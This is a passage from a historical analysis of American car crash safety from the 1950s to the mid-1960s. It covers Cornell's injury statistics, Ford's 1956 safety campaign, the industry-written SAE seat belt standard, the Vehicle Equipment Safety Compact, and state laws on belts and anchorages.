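Cornell's cases were also a selected group. More than 90 percent of Tourin's crashes were rural, and a car entered the files only if someone in it was hurt. This rule could hide the benefit of the devices Cornell wanted to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 drivers without belts crash, each alone in a car, and 300 are injured, 30 of them severely. If belts halve both figures, 150 are injured, 15 of them severely. Because the files would include only injured drivers, one in ten of whom has a severe injury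 in either case, they would show no benefit from belts that had spared 150 people from injury.

This problem affects Garrett's door study less than it otherwise would, because he also counted how often the doors opened. But it is a reason to think Cornell's figures understated what locks and belts achieved.

National statistics for 1956 did not separate deaths in cars from deaths in trucks and buses, so Tourin had to estimate the number killed in cars. He subtracted 8,430 pedestrians and cyclists from the total of 40,000 deaths, then removed a quarter of the rest on the assumption that they had been in other vehicles. This left 23,678 deaths in cars, an estimate he called conservative. Representative John Kyl of Iowa later gave a House subcommittee a figure of 29,850 for 1961. Total traffic deaths had fallen slightly between those years, so most of the gap must reflect different ways of counting.

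### A fleet too small to prove anything

Kyl was speaking at the August 1962 hearing on seat belt standards. The Commerce Department wrote to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce for the same hearing about its own vehicles, which it had been fitting with belts for over a year. The department said its vehicles had been in too few accidents to support a statistical conclusion, but that the circumstances of several major collisions showed that belts had prevented death or serious injury.

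The department was far from having enough cases, as a calculation shows. Besides the 29,850 deaths, Kyl reported 1,253,000 injuries to people in cars in 1961. Albaum gives 79 million registered cars for 1965, so if registrations grew in line with traffic, there were about 65 million in 1961. That works out to about one death for every 2,200 cars that year and one injury for every 52.

The table applies these rates to the department's 1,018 belted vehicles and to an illustrative fleet of 5,000. It assumes belts prevent 35 percent of deaths and injuries, although Kyl had used that percentage only for serious injuries.

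| Cars in the fleet | Deaths a year without belts | Deaths a year with belts | Injuries a year without belts | Injuries a year with belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,018 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | 13 |
| 5,000 (illustrative) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 96 | 63 |

Nobody could detect the difference between 2.3 deaths and 1.5. A year without a death among the 5,000 belted cars would prove little, because an unbelted fleet of the same size would also have none about one year in ten. In about one year in five, the belted fleet would have three or more deaths, which is more than the unbelted average.

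To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5 percent level of significance, the department would need a period long enough to expect about 57 deaths without belts. With 5,000 cars, that would take 25 years, even if everyone wore the belts. If only a third did, as in California, deaths would fall by about 12 percent and detecting the benefit would take more than two centuries.

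Injuries are a more promising measure because they are much more common. A drop from 96 to 63 in one year would be hard to explain by chance. But most of these injuries were minor, and the 35 percent referred to serious ones. Kyl said that 8.5 percent of disabling injuries left a permanent disability. If that is roughly the share of injuries that were serious, the larger fleet would have about eight serious injuries a year without belts and five with them. Even without belts, chance would produce five or fewer in about one year in six. Government drivers may also have been more careful than the public, which would make national rates the wrong comparison.

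The department was therefore right about its statistics. It supported the bill anyway, relying on the collisions it had examined and on what others had found about belts.

### Knowing how, and being able to prove it

The weak-data explanation combines two claims. One, that nobody knew how to protect people in a crash, was untrue for belts and doors by 1955. De Haven had shown why stopping distance and contact area matter, the Air Force had measured what a restrained body could withstand, and the police had identified what people were hitting. Cornell had also studied 1,039 survivors of light plane crashes and reported in 1953 that belts protected them. The claim is much more accurate for steering columns, because engineers understood the injury before they had a part that would prevent it.

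The other claim, that nobody could prove how much a feature would help or say which models were safer, was largely true through the 1950s. Estimates of seat belts' benefits varied so widely that a sceptic could dismiss them all. Some advocates said belts would save at least 15,000 lives a year. Moore considered the belt the most fundamental safety device then available but declined to give any number. Without comparisons between models, buyers who wanted a safer car had no reliable way to choose one, and a company that built one had no independent figures to advertise.

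But the companies had much the same evidence and reached different decisions. In 1955 the AMA, the carmakers' trade body, set up a committee on seat belts, chaired by Gandelot. Its report said that some of its engineers, who had more than 40 years' driving experience, considered belts "not essential for safe driving". The committee thought it would be unethical to recommend belts until somebody established whether they protected people or injured them.

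Gandelot said that research at Ohio State University had impressed the committee. The researchers had belted drugged dogs into a cage, dropped it, and found damage to the dogs' hearts and other organs. An engineer pointed out that the restraints were window-washers' belts strapped across the animals' stomachs. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the AMA never published it.

Ford and Chrysler began offering seat belts that year, while GM was still asking for proof. Poor data cannot explain that difference, although it gave GM a respectable argument. Poor data may also have limited what Ford and Chrysler did. Both sold belts only as an option, which would have been harder to defend if there had been a precise estimate of lives saved.

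### The data after 1966

The federal government began setting mandatory standards without first solving the data problem. Ten years after the 1966 Act, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on a bill, introduced in November 1975, to create a national centre for accident statistics (Senate Committee on Public Works, *National Center for Statistical Analysis of Highway Operations*, 1976). The bill's sponsor, William Hathaway of Maine, complained that the government had started its highway safety programmes before doing the research that should have supported them.

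Nobody at the hearing disputed that the data were poor. John Snow, who ran the federal safety agency, said that states still used different definitions, even of drunk driving. In January 1975 only 30 of 52 jurisdictions had met the federal requirement to analyse the traffic records they collected. A national file of all fatal crashes had begun only that spring, and Snow did not expect a representative sample of other crashes to be complete until 1980.

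John Versace of Ford said that several hundred thousand cases were on file, but that most were old, and that investigators had chosen many of the detailed ones because they were interesting rather than typical. He added that records could not separate the effect of better cars on the death rate from that of new freeways or driver training. Chrysler's Edward Heins said that his company fitted several types of door handle and suspected that some were more likely than others to open in a rollover. Its staff had searched the accident data for an answer without much success, more than twenty years after Cornell had identified bursting doors as a leading cause of death.

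GM now strongly supported better data. Its witness, David Martin, said that federal standards had often rested on intuition, and that nobody could yet tell whether the beams in car doors were worth their cost. He had a point, since the agency had relaxed a truck brake standard after it had already imposed heavy costs on the industry. But a company that opposes a rule can always ask for more evidence. Senator Robert Stafford asked Martin whether he wanted the agency to stop issuing standards until the centre had produced definitive figures, and Martin said no.

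So the government had required belts and other protective features in all new cars for years while the records were still inadequate. This suggests that weak data were not the main reason those features had been missing before 1966. Better evidence would not always have been enough either. Susan Baker, who had chaired the outside review of the new sampling system, told the senators that excellent data showed that motorcycle helmet laws saved lives, but Congress had just stopped the federal government from requiring states to have such laws.

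## 1955 to 1964: Standards written by the industry

By 1955 Ford's engineers thought the evidence on crash injuries was good enough to act on, and the company made safety a main theme in selling its 1956 cars. In November 1955 an SAE committee approved the society's first standard for car seat belts. No law required either step, so what followed is a fair test of how far the industry would go by choice.

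### Ford's 1956 safety package

Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a mirror with a plastic backing to hold the glass if it broke, and a steering wheel whose hub sat six inches below the rim. In a crash the wheel would collapse slowly and absorb much of the blow to the driver's chest. Seat belts cost extra, as did padding for the instrument panel and sun visors. According to Ronan, Ford charged $25 for the belts and padding together, and a pair of front belts installed by a dealer cost about $30.

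Ford was unsure how the public would respond to seat belts, so it did not make them standard. A belt cost the company about $5, so five belts in each of the 1.5 million cars it expected to sell would have cost $37.5 million. Two front belts in each car would have cost $15 million, which was less than the $21.8 million Ford budgeted for advertising that year.

Ford spent about a third of its advertising budget on promoting safety. Robert McNamara, a vice-president, had won over sceptical colleagues partly by warning that the government would step in if the industry did nothing. John Moore, the director of Cornell's crash injury programme, introduced the new models in a Ford-sponsored television programme. Dealers received photographs comparing crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets. In live television tests, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt.

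Chevrolet, the GM brand that competed most directly with Ford, had restyled its cars and was advertising power and racing wins, and in late December 1955 it began to pull ahead. In late January Ford's management ordered its publicity staff to play down safety, and by late summer Ford's advertisements did not mention it. Ford kept the safety features on its 1957 cars but added no new ones.

Nader gave another explanation for Ford's retreat, which Ronan repeats. He wrote that a GM executive called Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and that GM appealed to senior Ford men who had once worked for GM. GM supposedly feared that talk of crashes would put people off driving. Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford in the same weeks, so the timing fits either explanation.

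### Whether safety sold

Carmakers concluded that "safety doesn't sell". Nash, a smaller company, had already put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and reported a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. George Romney, who ran Nash's successor, American Motors, told Congress in 1957 that customers had wanted the belts taken out.

Ford's 1956 sales are poor evidence for the saying, although later accounts often treat them as proof. The whole market shrank that year, but the Ford brand's share rose from 21.9 to 23.1 percent. Chevrolet's share rose more, from 22.8 to 26.3 percent, but GM's total share did not change, so its other brands lost about as much as Chevrolet gained. Perhaps Ford would have done better with different advertisements. But some Ford division officials believed the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than they expected in a bad year, though they had reason to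 defend it.

Belt orders are a more direct measure of demand. In November 1956 Ford announced that one buyer in seven had ordered seat belts and 45 percent had ordered padding. By comparison, 25 percent of Ford buyers had chosen automatic transmission in its first year, and only 4 percent had chosen power steering.

Ronan also cites a lower figure for belts, 11.2 percent of 1956 Fords. Shortages may account for some of the difference. McNamara testified that demand had far exceeded the company's expectations, that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month suddenly had to provide 1,000 a day, and that Ford could not keep its dealers stocked. The Detroit Bureau (2021) gives a much lower figure, fewer than 2 percent of buyers, which is hard to reconcile with the Ford division's own report of about 11 percent of 1,468,730 customers.

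Ronan estimates that at most 5 to 7 percent of 1956 buyers across the industry bought belts. If that estimate and the 11.2 percent figure for Ford are both right, only about 3 to 6 percent of buyers of other makes bought them. Ford's advertising probably explains part of the gap, although a safety campaign also attracts people who already want belts.

The demand was therefore real, and competition had some effect. GM, which had said it would not offer belts, began selling them as an option in late 1955. But at least six in seven Ford buyers still went without belts, whereas the door latches and steering wheels protected every Ford buyer, including those with no interest in safety.

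Ronan argues that Ford's retreat delayed the adoption of belts by ten years and that 200,000 people died as a result. That number is much too high. It relies on Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 people a year, nearly four times Cornell's figure of 5,500. It also assumes that if Ford had continued the campaign, everyone would soon have had belts and worn them.

### The committee that wrote the belt standard

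Buyers who wanted a seat belt in 1956 could not easily tell a good one from a bad one. Early that year Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, put 39 brands through tests that Cornell's aeronautical laboratory had devised. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured, and 26 brands failed. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as options.

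Insurers had already tried to get a common standard. In November 1954 their trade association asked the American Standards Association (ASA), which wrote standards through committees of all the interested organisations, to start work on one. The ASA held three meetings between June 1955 and March 1956. Most participants wanted to go ahead, but the SAE and AMA representatives objected. The AMA said the project was premature and would duplicate SAE's work. The ASA's highway traffic board then balloted its members, found no consensus and dropped the idea.

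The SAE committee's first seat belt standard, in November 1955, required a complete belt, fastened in a loop, to hold 3,000 pounds, a figure apparently taken from aviation. That was just enough to hold a 150-pound person at 20 g, or a 200-pound person at only 15 g.

By June 1961 SAE had raised the figure to 4,000 pounds, which would hold the heavier person at 20 g but still left little margin for the peak forces of a real crash. GSA had required 5,000 pounds for government cars since January 1960, and manufacturers could meet that figure cheaply. A 1961 price list in the hearing record of the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce shows that Jeffrey-Allan Industries of Chicago sold a 4,000-pound belt for $9.95 and a 5,000-pound belt for $10.95.

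Henry Wakeland, a consultant and former engineer for a carmaker, suggested in a statement for the August 1962 hearing that SAE could have defined two grades of belt. Because it did not, a state that relied on SAE's standard could not exclude the weaker belts. He thought that people who paid directly for safety equipment viewed its importance differently from those who did not.

The AMA sent Congress a list of the committee's members for the same hearing:

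| Employer or affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Chrysler | 3, including the chairman |
| Ford | 2, including the vice-chairman |
| General Motors | 2 |
| American Motors | 1 |
| Studebaker | 1 |
| Belt manufacturers | 2 |
| Insurance organisations | 2 |
| National Safety Council | 1 |
| Cornell's crash injury programme | 1 |
| UCLA | 1 |
| US Air Force | 1 |
| Consumers Union | 1 |

Nine of the eighteen therefore worked for carmakers. The other nine included some of the people best qualified to challenge them. Stapp represented the Air Force, Severy represented UCLA, and Tourin, who wrote Cornell's study of ejection, had moved to Consumers Union. The carmakers' members did not all agree with each other. Gandelot of GM, who had doubted that belts did any good, sat on the committee with Alex Haynes, the Ford engineer behind the 1956 package.

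SAE's rules required members to act as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers, but the voting rules mattered more. According to Wakeland, a new standard needed the agreement of three-quarters of the committee and then of three-quarters of a higher SAE body. If all eighteen committee members voted, fourteen had to agree, so any five could block a new standard, and GM and Chrysler together had five members.

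The carmakers could not pass a standard without outside support. When neither side could get fourteen votes, the existing text stayed in force, which suited whoever preferred the weaker requirement. Wakeland warned that such a rule encouraged the "lowest common denominator" and noted that SAE's technical committees got all their money from industry. Nobody has a record of who argued for what, so this does not prove that carmakers kept the figure at 4,000 pounds, but it does make the slow movement from 3,000 to 4,000 pounds unsurprising.

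### From SAE's standard to federal law

In the 1961 text of its standard, SAE discouraged its use in state or federal laws that were hard to revise, because it expected to change the requirements often as experience and technology advanced. This concern was reasonable for a new product, since a state that had written the original 3,000-pound figure into a statute would have needed a new statute to raise it.

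In a letter of 16 August 1962 about the federal belt bill, the AMA instead asked Congress to require that federal standards "conform to the applicable standards developed by nationally recognized professional societies". Karl Richards, the AMA manager who wrote the letter, agreed with the bill's aims but warned that a federal standard that differed from SAE's "would create confusion".

SAE and the AMA were separate organisations with compatible positions. SAE objected to laws that fixed the wording of its standards, and the AMA wanted the government to follow whatever the professional societies decided. If Congress had agreed, a committee on which carmakers held half the seats would in effect have written federal law.

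Wakeland proposed nearly the opposite amendment. He wanted the Secretary of Commerce to consider every relevant profession and interest, without giving any of them disproportionate weight or a veto. Horace Campbell of the Colorado Medical Society, also writing in support of the bill, called the industry's current standard "not realistic" and said it existed only because federal authorities had already set one for aircraft.

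Congress adopted neither amendment. *Public Law 88-201* (1963), which President Johnson signed on 13 December, required the Secretary of Commerce to publish minimum standards for seat belts within a year. Once the standards took effect, it became illegal to make or sell belts in interstate commerce that did not meet them. The maximum penalties were the same as in the 1962 bill, but unlike in that bill, they applied only to someone who broke the law "knowingly and willfully".

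The government then wrote the standard with SAE's help. That October, Neff (1964) reported in *Federal Seat-Belt Regulation* that SAE and the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, worked on the draft together. Neff by then chaired the SAE committee and was apparently the belt manufacturer's representative of that name on the 1962 list. If so, the chair had passed from Chrysler to a supplier.

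SAE approved its new text on 19 November 1964, and Commerce Secretary Luther Hodges signed the federal version thirteen days later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Standards for Seat Belts for Use in Motor Vehicles* (1964) describes the two as "essentially the same". The AMA therefore got much of what it wanted, though the law did not require it.

But the law had also changed SAE's standard. SAE International's *Motor Vehicle Seat Belt Assemblies* (1963), the April version, covered only lap belts. Congress had defined a seat belt as any strap or similar device for securing a passenger, and according to Neff, the legal interpretation of the act required the standard to cover shoulder harnesses and child restraints as well. The November 1964 edition, SAE International's *Motor Vehicle Seat Belt Assemblies* (1964), added both.

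The requirements for lap belts had also become stricter since 1961:

| Requirement for a lap belt | SAE, June 1961 | Federal, December 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum strength of the webbing | 4,000 pounds | 6,000 pounds |
| Minimum strength of the assembled belt, in a loop | 4,000 pounds | 5,000 pounds |
| Maximum stretch of the webbing under 2,500 pounds | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| Minimum webbing strength after the abrasion test | 3,600 pounds | 75 percent of original strength, so at least 4,500 pounds |
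| Maximum force to open the buckle | 45 pounds, with 250 pounds still on the belt | 30 pounds, with 150 pounds still on the belt |

The webbing needs less strength than the table might suggest, because each side of a loop carries half the load. When an assembled belt holds 5,000 pounds, the webbing on each side holds 2,500, and the rest of its 6,000-pound strength allows for wear and sunlight. Part of the drop from 45 to 30 pounds in the maximum force allowed to open the buckle reflects an easier test, because a buckle opens more easily when the belt is under less tension. The lower limit would still have helped an injured person hanging in a belt.

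These changes count against the simplest version of the industry-dominance explanation, that carmakers used SAE to keep standards weak. Carmakers were still taking part when the committee agreed to raise the required strength of the assembled belt by a quarter and of the webbing by half. Some of the increases may also predate the law, because SAE had revised its text in April 1963, before Congress acted.

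The evidence better fits a more modest version of the explanation. On belt strength, the industry's committee twice followed a government standard, the second time while working with the government under a legal deadline. SAE had started from a figure used in aviation, and the new 5,000-pound requirement for the assembled belt was the one GSA had been using for nearly five years.

The delay probably caused few deaths compared with the absence of belts. Campbell, who thought the standard inadequate, admitted that "the poorest seat belt is better than none at all". The American Medical Association seemed to accept the quality of belts that met SAE's standard, since its June 1962 request to carmakers specified SAE-approved ones.

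### The American Seat Belt Council

In July 1961 belt manufacturers founded the American Seat Belt Council, whose members promised to meet or exceed SAE's standard. The Council hired the Robert W. Hunt Company, an independent laboratory in Chicago, to test an applicant's belts before admission and frequently afterwards. The laboratory collected samples from factories without warning and bought others in shops. Members whose belts passed could attach the Council's seal, and the Council could expel any member who failed to keep up the standard.

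This voluntary scheme was well designed, because manufacturers could not choose which belts the laboratory tested and would have been embarrassed to lose the seal. By August 1962 the Council had not expelled any members, perhaps because all their belts were good enough or because it dealt with failures quietly. The laboratory's pass rates might have shown which explanation was right.

The obvious weakness was that many companies did not belong to the Council. It gave Congress the names of 33 active members and 37 nonmembers, two of which had applied to join. Some members made only webbing or buckles, so the share of belt brands with a seal may have been smaller than the share of companies that belonged. Some nonmembers probably made good belts, but a company with bad ones had the least reason to pay for membership and submit to tests, and the Council could not expel a company that had never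 joined.

Robert Davis, vice-president of the belt maker Davis Aircraft Products, accepted this when he testified for the federal bill. He said there would be little need for the law if every manufacturer joined the Council, but not all of them had. Honest manufacturers also had a commercial reason to support the bill, since cheap belts that broke would undercut their prices and damage confidence in the product.

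The seal certified only that a belt met SAE's 4,000-pound requirement, so buyers could not use it to identify stronger belts. The requirement was too low, and more frequent testing would not have corrected that.

### A standard for the belt but not for the car

Industry control may have affected which parts had standards more than how strict those standards were. SAE's belt committee started with a product that carmakers mostly bought from other companies. In a footnote to its 1961 text, the committee warned that passing the test did not guarantee that the reinforcing plates or the car's structure would be strong enough to hold the belt.

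In the 1956 Chevrolet and Buick, a seat belt coming up from the floor had to cross sharp metal edges at the base of the front seat, which could slice through the webbing unless the mechanic bent or cut some of the metal away. Fitting belts to a car that was not designed for them took two or three hours of labour, and an owner who drilled through the floor at home risked hitting a fuel line.

SAE approved a recommended practice for seat belt anchorages in November 1961, shortly before several states began to require anchorages in new cars. The test was demanding, since the structure had to withstand 5,000 pounds on each of two belts at the same time, more than SAE then required of the belts themselves. Until then, in the six years since SAE's first belt standard, the carmakers on its committees had written requirements for their suppliers' belts but not for the part of the car that held them.

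The same division appears in the government's case for the federal law. Under Secretary of Commerce Edward Gudeman told the House committee that the belt was "a unique item of personal safety equipment" that came from aircraft, rather than an exclusively automotive feature. This made federal regulation of belts easier to justify, but it did not support regulating doors, seats or steering columns. The surgeons' 1955 list had included doors, seats and interiors, and the 1963 law covered none of them. The belt committee's history alone does not show how hard SAE worked on those other parts.

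SAE's rules also stated that following its standards was "entirely voluntary" and that nobody had committed to do so. Manufacturers could therefore have ignored even a perfect belt standard written by people with no connection to the industry.

Industry dominance of SAE cannot fully explain why belts remained optional, because Congress also chose not to require them. Representative Kyl introduced a bill in January 1961 to require belts in all new cars, but Congress passed the narrower Public Law 88-201, under which a company could be prosecuted for selling substandard belts but a carmaker could still legally sell cars without any. That remained the federal position until the 1966 Act repealed the belt law, as U.S. Code's *Seat Belt Regulation* (1995) records. Until then, the only laws requiring belts in new cars sold to the public were those of individual states and the District of Columbia.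 Automotive Fleet's *Fleets Go for Seat Belts* reported that fifteen states and the District had passed such laws by the time it was published.

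## 1956 to 1965: Congress leaves cars to the states

In 1963 Congress let the states decide whether new cars needed seat belts, continuing a habit that dated from its first long inquiry into road deaths. Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat, began that inquiry in 1956. He believed strongly in states' rights, but that year he had also won a federal refrigerator law over the industry's objections. Children had been suffocating in abandoned refrigerators, so the law required doors that opened from the inside rather than relying on children to behave better.

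The House resolution behind the inquiry listed speed, drinking, poor vehicle inspection, lax state laws and bad roads as possible causes of the rising toll, but not the design of cars. Roberts's five-member subcommittee began hearings in July 1956 and, according to Weingroff, heard from hundreds of experts around the country.

### Nineteen recommendations and a warning

The subcommittee's first report, in January 1957, made nineteen recommendations. The first was that states and towns apply the Action Program more aggressively, and most of the others dealt with the same subject. Only one dealt directly with the design of new cars, calling for more research on safe design and less emphasis on speed and horsepower.

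The members thought the federal government had "a definite responsibility" for traffic safety because it paid for highways and had constitutional power over interstate commerce. But they were "not prepared to recommend any Federal regulatory legislation" like the rules for aviation. They wanted to give the states the first chance, but warned that if states and towns kept lagging behind public opinion, people would increasingly demand that Congress act.

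Roberts lost patience sooner than his colleagues, and in 1958 he introduced a bill requiring the Secretary of Commerce to prescribe "reasonable safety devices" for all new cars. He argued that engineers already knew which parts of a car were injuring people, and that padding should not be an expensive option for "just the wealthy few". The bill failed. Members of that Congress introduced about 50 bills and resolutions on traffic safety, nearly a fifth of which called for federal standards for safety devices or practices. Four of the 50 or so passed, including one on awards for heroism in accidents, but none of the four set standards for the design of cars.

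*The Safety Enigma* (Sports Illustrated, January 1962) called Roberts "the most aggressive crusader for traffic safety on Capitol Hill". His critics thought he was unfair to carmakers. William Ullman, a columnist for *Automotive News*, complained in 1958 that Roberts never mentioned the industry's research grants, which came to more than $1.5 million that year.

### The Commerce Department's 1959 report

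In 1956 Congress also ordered the Commerce Department to study what the federal government could do about highway safety. The Bureau of Public Roads wrote the report, *The Federal Role in Highway Safety*, which reached Congress early in 1959.

The Bureau was more critical of cars than most officials of the time. It doubted the common claim that drivers caused nine accidents in ten, because driver, car and road affect one another and a crash often destroys the evidence of a fault in the car. It criticised bumpers shaped for style, tail fins that blocked the view, small wipers and inadequate brakes. Most of these faults make crashes more likely or hurt pedestrians, and have little to do with the second collision.

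The Bureau also forecast 51,000 deaths a year by 1975. Yet it concluded that federal authority was "too remote and unwieldy for direct intervention" and that state and local officials must always lead. It would consider any measure except federal action that might intrude on their powers. Its main proposals were a board to coordinate federal agencies and a national register of drivers who had lost their licences.

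The report never defined a federal role in vehicle safety. Nader pointed out that the Automotive Safety Foundation and the National Safety Council had seen a draft, and suggested that this might be why. A simpler explanation is that President Eisenhower had warned for years against taking over the work of the states, and his own Commerce Department was unlikely to recommend it.

At a hearing in July 1959, Representative Charles Bennett of Florida argued that carmakers could not regulate themselves because a company that made a safer but more expensive car would lose buyers to its rivals, whatever its executives wanted. The AMA supported the aims of the safety bills before the subcommittee but opposed every bill, and Roberts called its statement a "yo-yo".

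### How the interstate compact worked

Congress had meanwhile offered the states a way to act together. John Beamer of Indiana, a Republican on Roberts's subcommittee, proposed giving them advance consent to make agreements on traffic safety. Both houses passed the measure unanimously, and it became *Public Law 85-684* (1958) on 20 August. Its preamble described cooperation among the states as "the greatest hope" of dealing with the problem. The law's list of purposes, which was not meant to be complete, included research into safe car design but not rules for it.

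Almost two years later, in July 1960, L. S. Harris, who ran the association of state motor vehicle administrators, wrote that no state had made any move to use the law. He warned that the states' failure to act would "inevitably result in federal intervention". Roberts had already said in January that Congress could not "hide behind the cloak of states rights".

The Western Governors' Conference and the Council of State Governments sponsored a model compact in 1961, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission* (1978), a review of whether Texas should remain a member. New York was the first state to adopt it, in 1962, four years after Congress had given its consent. The compact needed six states to take effect.

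The compact's full text appears in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Vehicle Equipment Safety Compact*, the law by which that state joined in 1963. One stated aim was to shorten the time between developing "demonstrably and scientifically sound safety features" and using them in vehicles. The compact created VESC, in which each member state had one commissioner and one vote.

To make a rule, VESC first had to study an item of equipment and publish a report. It then had to wait at least 60 days before holding a hearing. After the hearing, it could issue a rule if a majority of all the commissioners, not just those present, voted for it. Each state's motor vehicle agency then had six months to adopt the rule. An agency could refuse only if it held its own public hearing and found that public safety required something different.

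If a state's agency used its full six months, a rule would not take effect there until at least eight months after VESC's report. A state could also require its legislature to approve each rule. North Carolina did so when it joined, so no VESC rule would apply there until the General Assembly passed an act.

VESC could not fine a carmaker or stop the sale of a car. Its rules became law only in the states that adopted them, and each state had to enforce them with its own officials. The states wanted to keep enforcement in their own hands, which the Texas review lists among the compact's objectives.

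Member states funded VESC, splitting a third of its budget equally and the rest in proportion to their registered vehicles. Texas paid $2,658 in 1964 and $5,137 in 1970, and was the third-largest contributor over those years. If Texas had about 6 percent of the vehicles in 42 member states, the formula implies total dues of about $107,000 in 1970. Ford and Chrysler together had given Cornell's crash researchers nearly twice that much a year in the mid-1950s. VESC could pay for tests only if a government agency supplied the money. By 1978 it had two permanent staff.

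VESC was better designed in one respect than the SAE committee that wrote the belt standard, because the compact barred its commissioners, employees and contractors from having a financial interest in making or selling vehicles or equipment. But the compact also required VESC to give "due regard" to standards recommended by professional and technical associations, which would include SAE. VESC had so few people of its own that it would have found it hard to do otherwise.

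### What VESC produced

VESC issued five rules between 1964 and 1970, covering new tyres, retreaded tyres, brake linings, safety glass, and towing devices and methods. The rule for new car tyres was Regulation V-1, so it was presumably the first. Some of the others may have come after the 1966 Act, but none of the five covered belts, anchorages, door locks, steering columns or padding. Only the safety glass rule had much bearing on the second collision.

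The Senate was unwilling to rely on the states even for tyres. On 29 March 1966 it passed a federal tyre safety bill by 79 votes to 0 (Voteview, *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 287*).

Few states adopted what VESC wrote. The Texas reviewers surveyed 29 members:

| Rules adopted, out of five | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All five | 3 |
| Two | 2 |
| At least one | 4 |
| None | 20 |

If the four states in the third row adopted one rule each, the 29 states made 23 of 145 possible adoptions, or about one in six. Texas adopted none, even though its commissioner supported VESC's recommendations and was vice-chairman from 1967 through 1969.

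These figures are somewhat unfair to VESC, because the 1966 Act removed much of the reason to adopt its rules. Where a federal standard covered an aspect of vehicle performance, any state standard on that aspect had to be identical. In a June 1972 letter, the federal safety agency told the tyre makers' association that the federal standard had invalidated state laws requiring car tyres to meet V-1 (Schneider, *FMVSS Interpretation*, 1972). From 1970 seven states stopped taking an active part in VESC, though three returned in 1973. Some thought that other organisations with larger staffs could do the same work, and some had legislatures that would not pay.

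Roberts lost his seat in November 1964, when Barry Goldwater's popularity in Alabama unseated five Democratic congressmen. He then changed sides, in a sense, serving as VESC's counsel from 1965 to 1972.

### The state belt laws

States that acted on their own did more for crashworthiness than VESC. WPR's *The Surprisingly Controversial History Of Seat Belts* dates the first belt requirement, Wisconsin's, to 25 September 1961. Automotive Fleet's *Hotline News* (1963) lists four more states whose laws had taken effect or soon would. Connecticut's two laws appear in *Starr Mill*, a local history. The North Carolina General Assembly set that state's requirement in *An Act to Require Seat Belt Anchorages on Certain Motor Vehicles* (1961).

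| State | Required in new cars | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Front belts | Law of September 1961, for 1962 and later models |
| Connecticut | Anchorages | Law of 1961 |
| North Carolina | Anchorages for two front belts | Law of June 1961, in force from 1 July 1962 |
| Virginia | Belts | In force in 1963 |
| Mississippi | Belts | In force in 1963 |
| Connecticut | Belts | Law of 1963 |
| Rhode Island | Belts | In force in 1964 |
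| New York | Belts | In force in 1965 |

More states followed. In 1963, Time's *The Belts Have Fastened* reported that six states and the District of Columbia had belt laws and that bills were pending in 30 other states. The total later reached at least fifteen.

North Carolina's law also barred the sale of belts that could not hold 5,000 pounds, which was 1,000 pounds more than SAE required at the time. A state could therefore set a stricter standard than the industry's.

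### How anchorages and belts reached every state

Carmakers put seat belt anchorages in every car, including those sold in states that did not require them, which is the best evidence that state laws could work.

Manufacturers began equipping all their new cars with seat belt anchorage points with the 1962 models, although some accounts say the 1963 models. In October 1961, when the 1962 models were new, the Anaheim Gazette (1961) printed an appeal for seat belts that said all new models had anchorage points that year. Automotive Fleet wrote in February 1963 that all cars had had them since the 1962 models came out, and Kahane gives the same date. The confusion may come from laws like North Carolina's, which took effect in July 1962, shortly before the 1963 models went on sale.

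The carmakers had resisted installing seat belt anchorages for years. In October 1958 Roberts complained to a conference of governors that the industry had not "even seen fit to build attachment points for seat belts at the factory". Moynihan wrote the following spring that these would cost about 50 cents a car and that manufacturers objected mainly to the cost. At the July 1959 hearing, GM's witness said it was enough to send dealers instructions for installing belts. Ford had no definite plans. Chrysler planned to mark the floor of its 1960 models to show where to drill, and only American Motors expected to weld in brackets soon.

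Two years later, after legislatures had begun to require anchorages, all five major manufacturers agreed to fit them. An anchorage is part of the car's floor, and building one floor for North Carolina and another for Georgia to save 50 cents would have made little sense. North Carolina's law also covered any new car sold after 1 July 1962, whenever it was built, so a 1962 model without anchorages would have become illegal to register there if it had not sold by then.

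The companies also faced pressure from outside the state laws. American Motors had begun to act in 1959, Representative Kyl had introduced his federal belt bill in January 1961, and doctors and public health officials were campaigning for belts. The companies might have agreed to fit anchorages within a few years anyway. But only the state laws set a deadline, which probably explains why the whole industry acted at the same time, in 1961.

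North Carolina also set a strength requirement before the industry did. Its June 1961 law required each anchorage to support a belt load of 5,000 pounds. SAE issued a recommended practice with the same load five months later.

Belts themselves took longer. Wisconsin's law required them in 1962 cars, but only a little over 15 percent of the 6.9 million cars built that year had them, including those that dealers had fitted. The Texas reviewers believed that when one state adopted a safety code, most manufacturers followed it everywhere to avoid losing that market or having to make two versions, but Wisconsin's law did not have that effect.

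This was because, once every floor had anchorages, a dealer in Wisconsin could bolt in the belts and the factory did not need to build a separate version of the car. Belts were also more expensive. Automotive Fleet put the cost of fitting them to all new cars at $75 million a year, or about $11 a car, more than twenty times Moynihan's figure for anchorages.

Early in 1963 Ford reportedly proposed to the AMA that all new cars have seat belts from 1964. Some competitors suspected that Ford wanted to offset bad publicity about its racing programme. Studebaker made belts standard before the larger companies did. By March 1965 the industry had moved on to the rear seats, according to Lewis's *Report From the Editor* (1965). Chrysler was making rear belts standard from 1 April, and Ford and American Motors planned to do so with their 1966 models.

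Even then, Lewis noted, the standard front and rear belts would both be "delete options", which buyers could choose to leave off the car. This was still a large improvement on having to order belts as an extra.

The states deserve part of the credit. Only a handful of belt laws were in force when Ford made its proposal, and New York's was still two years away, so carmakers were responding less to existing laws than to the likelihood of many more. They were also responding to their customers. Belt production had risen from 4 million in 1961 to 8 million in 1962, which cast doubt on the old saying that safety did not sell. An agreement among all the companies also met Bennett's objection, because no carmaker would be at a disadvantage if its rivals had to raise their prices too.

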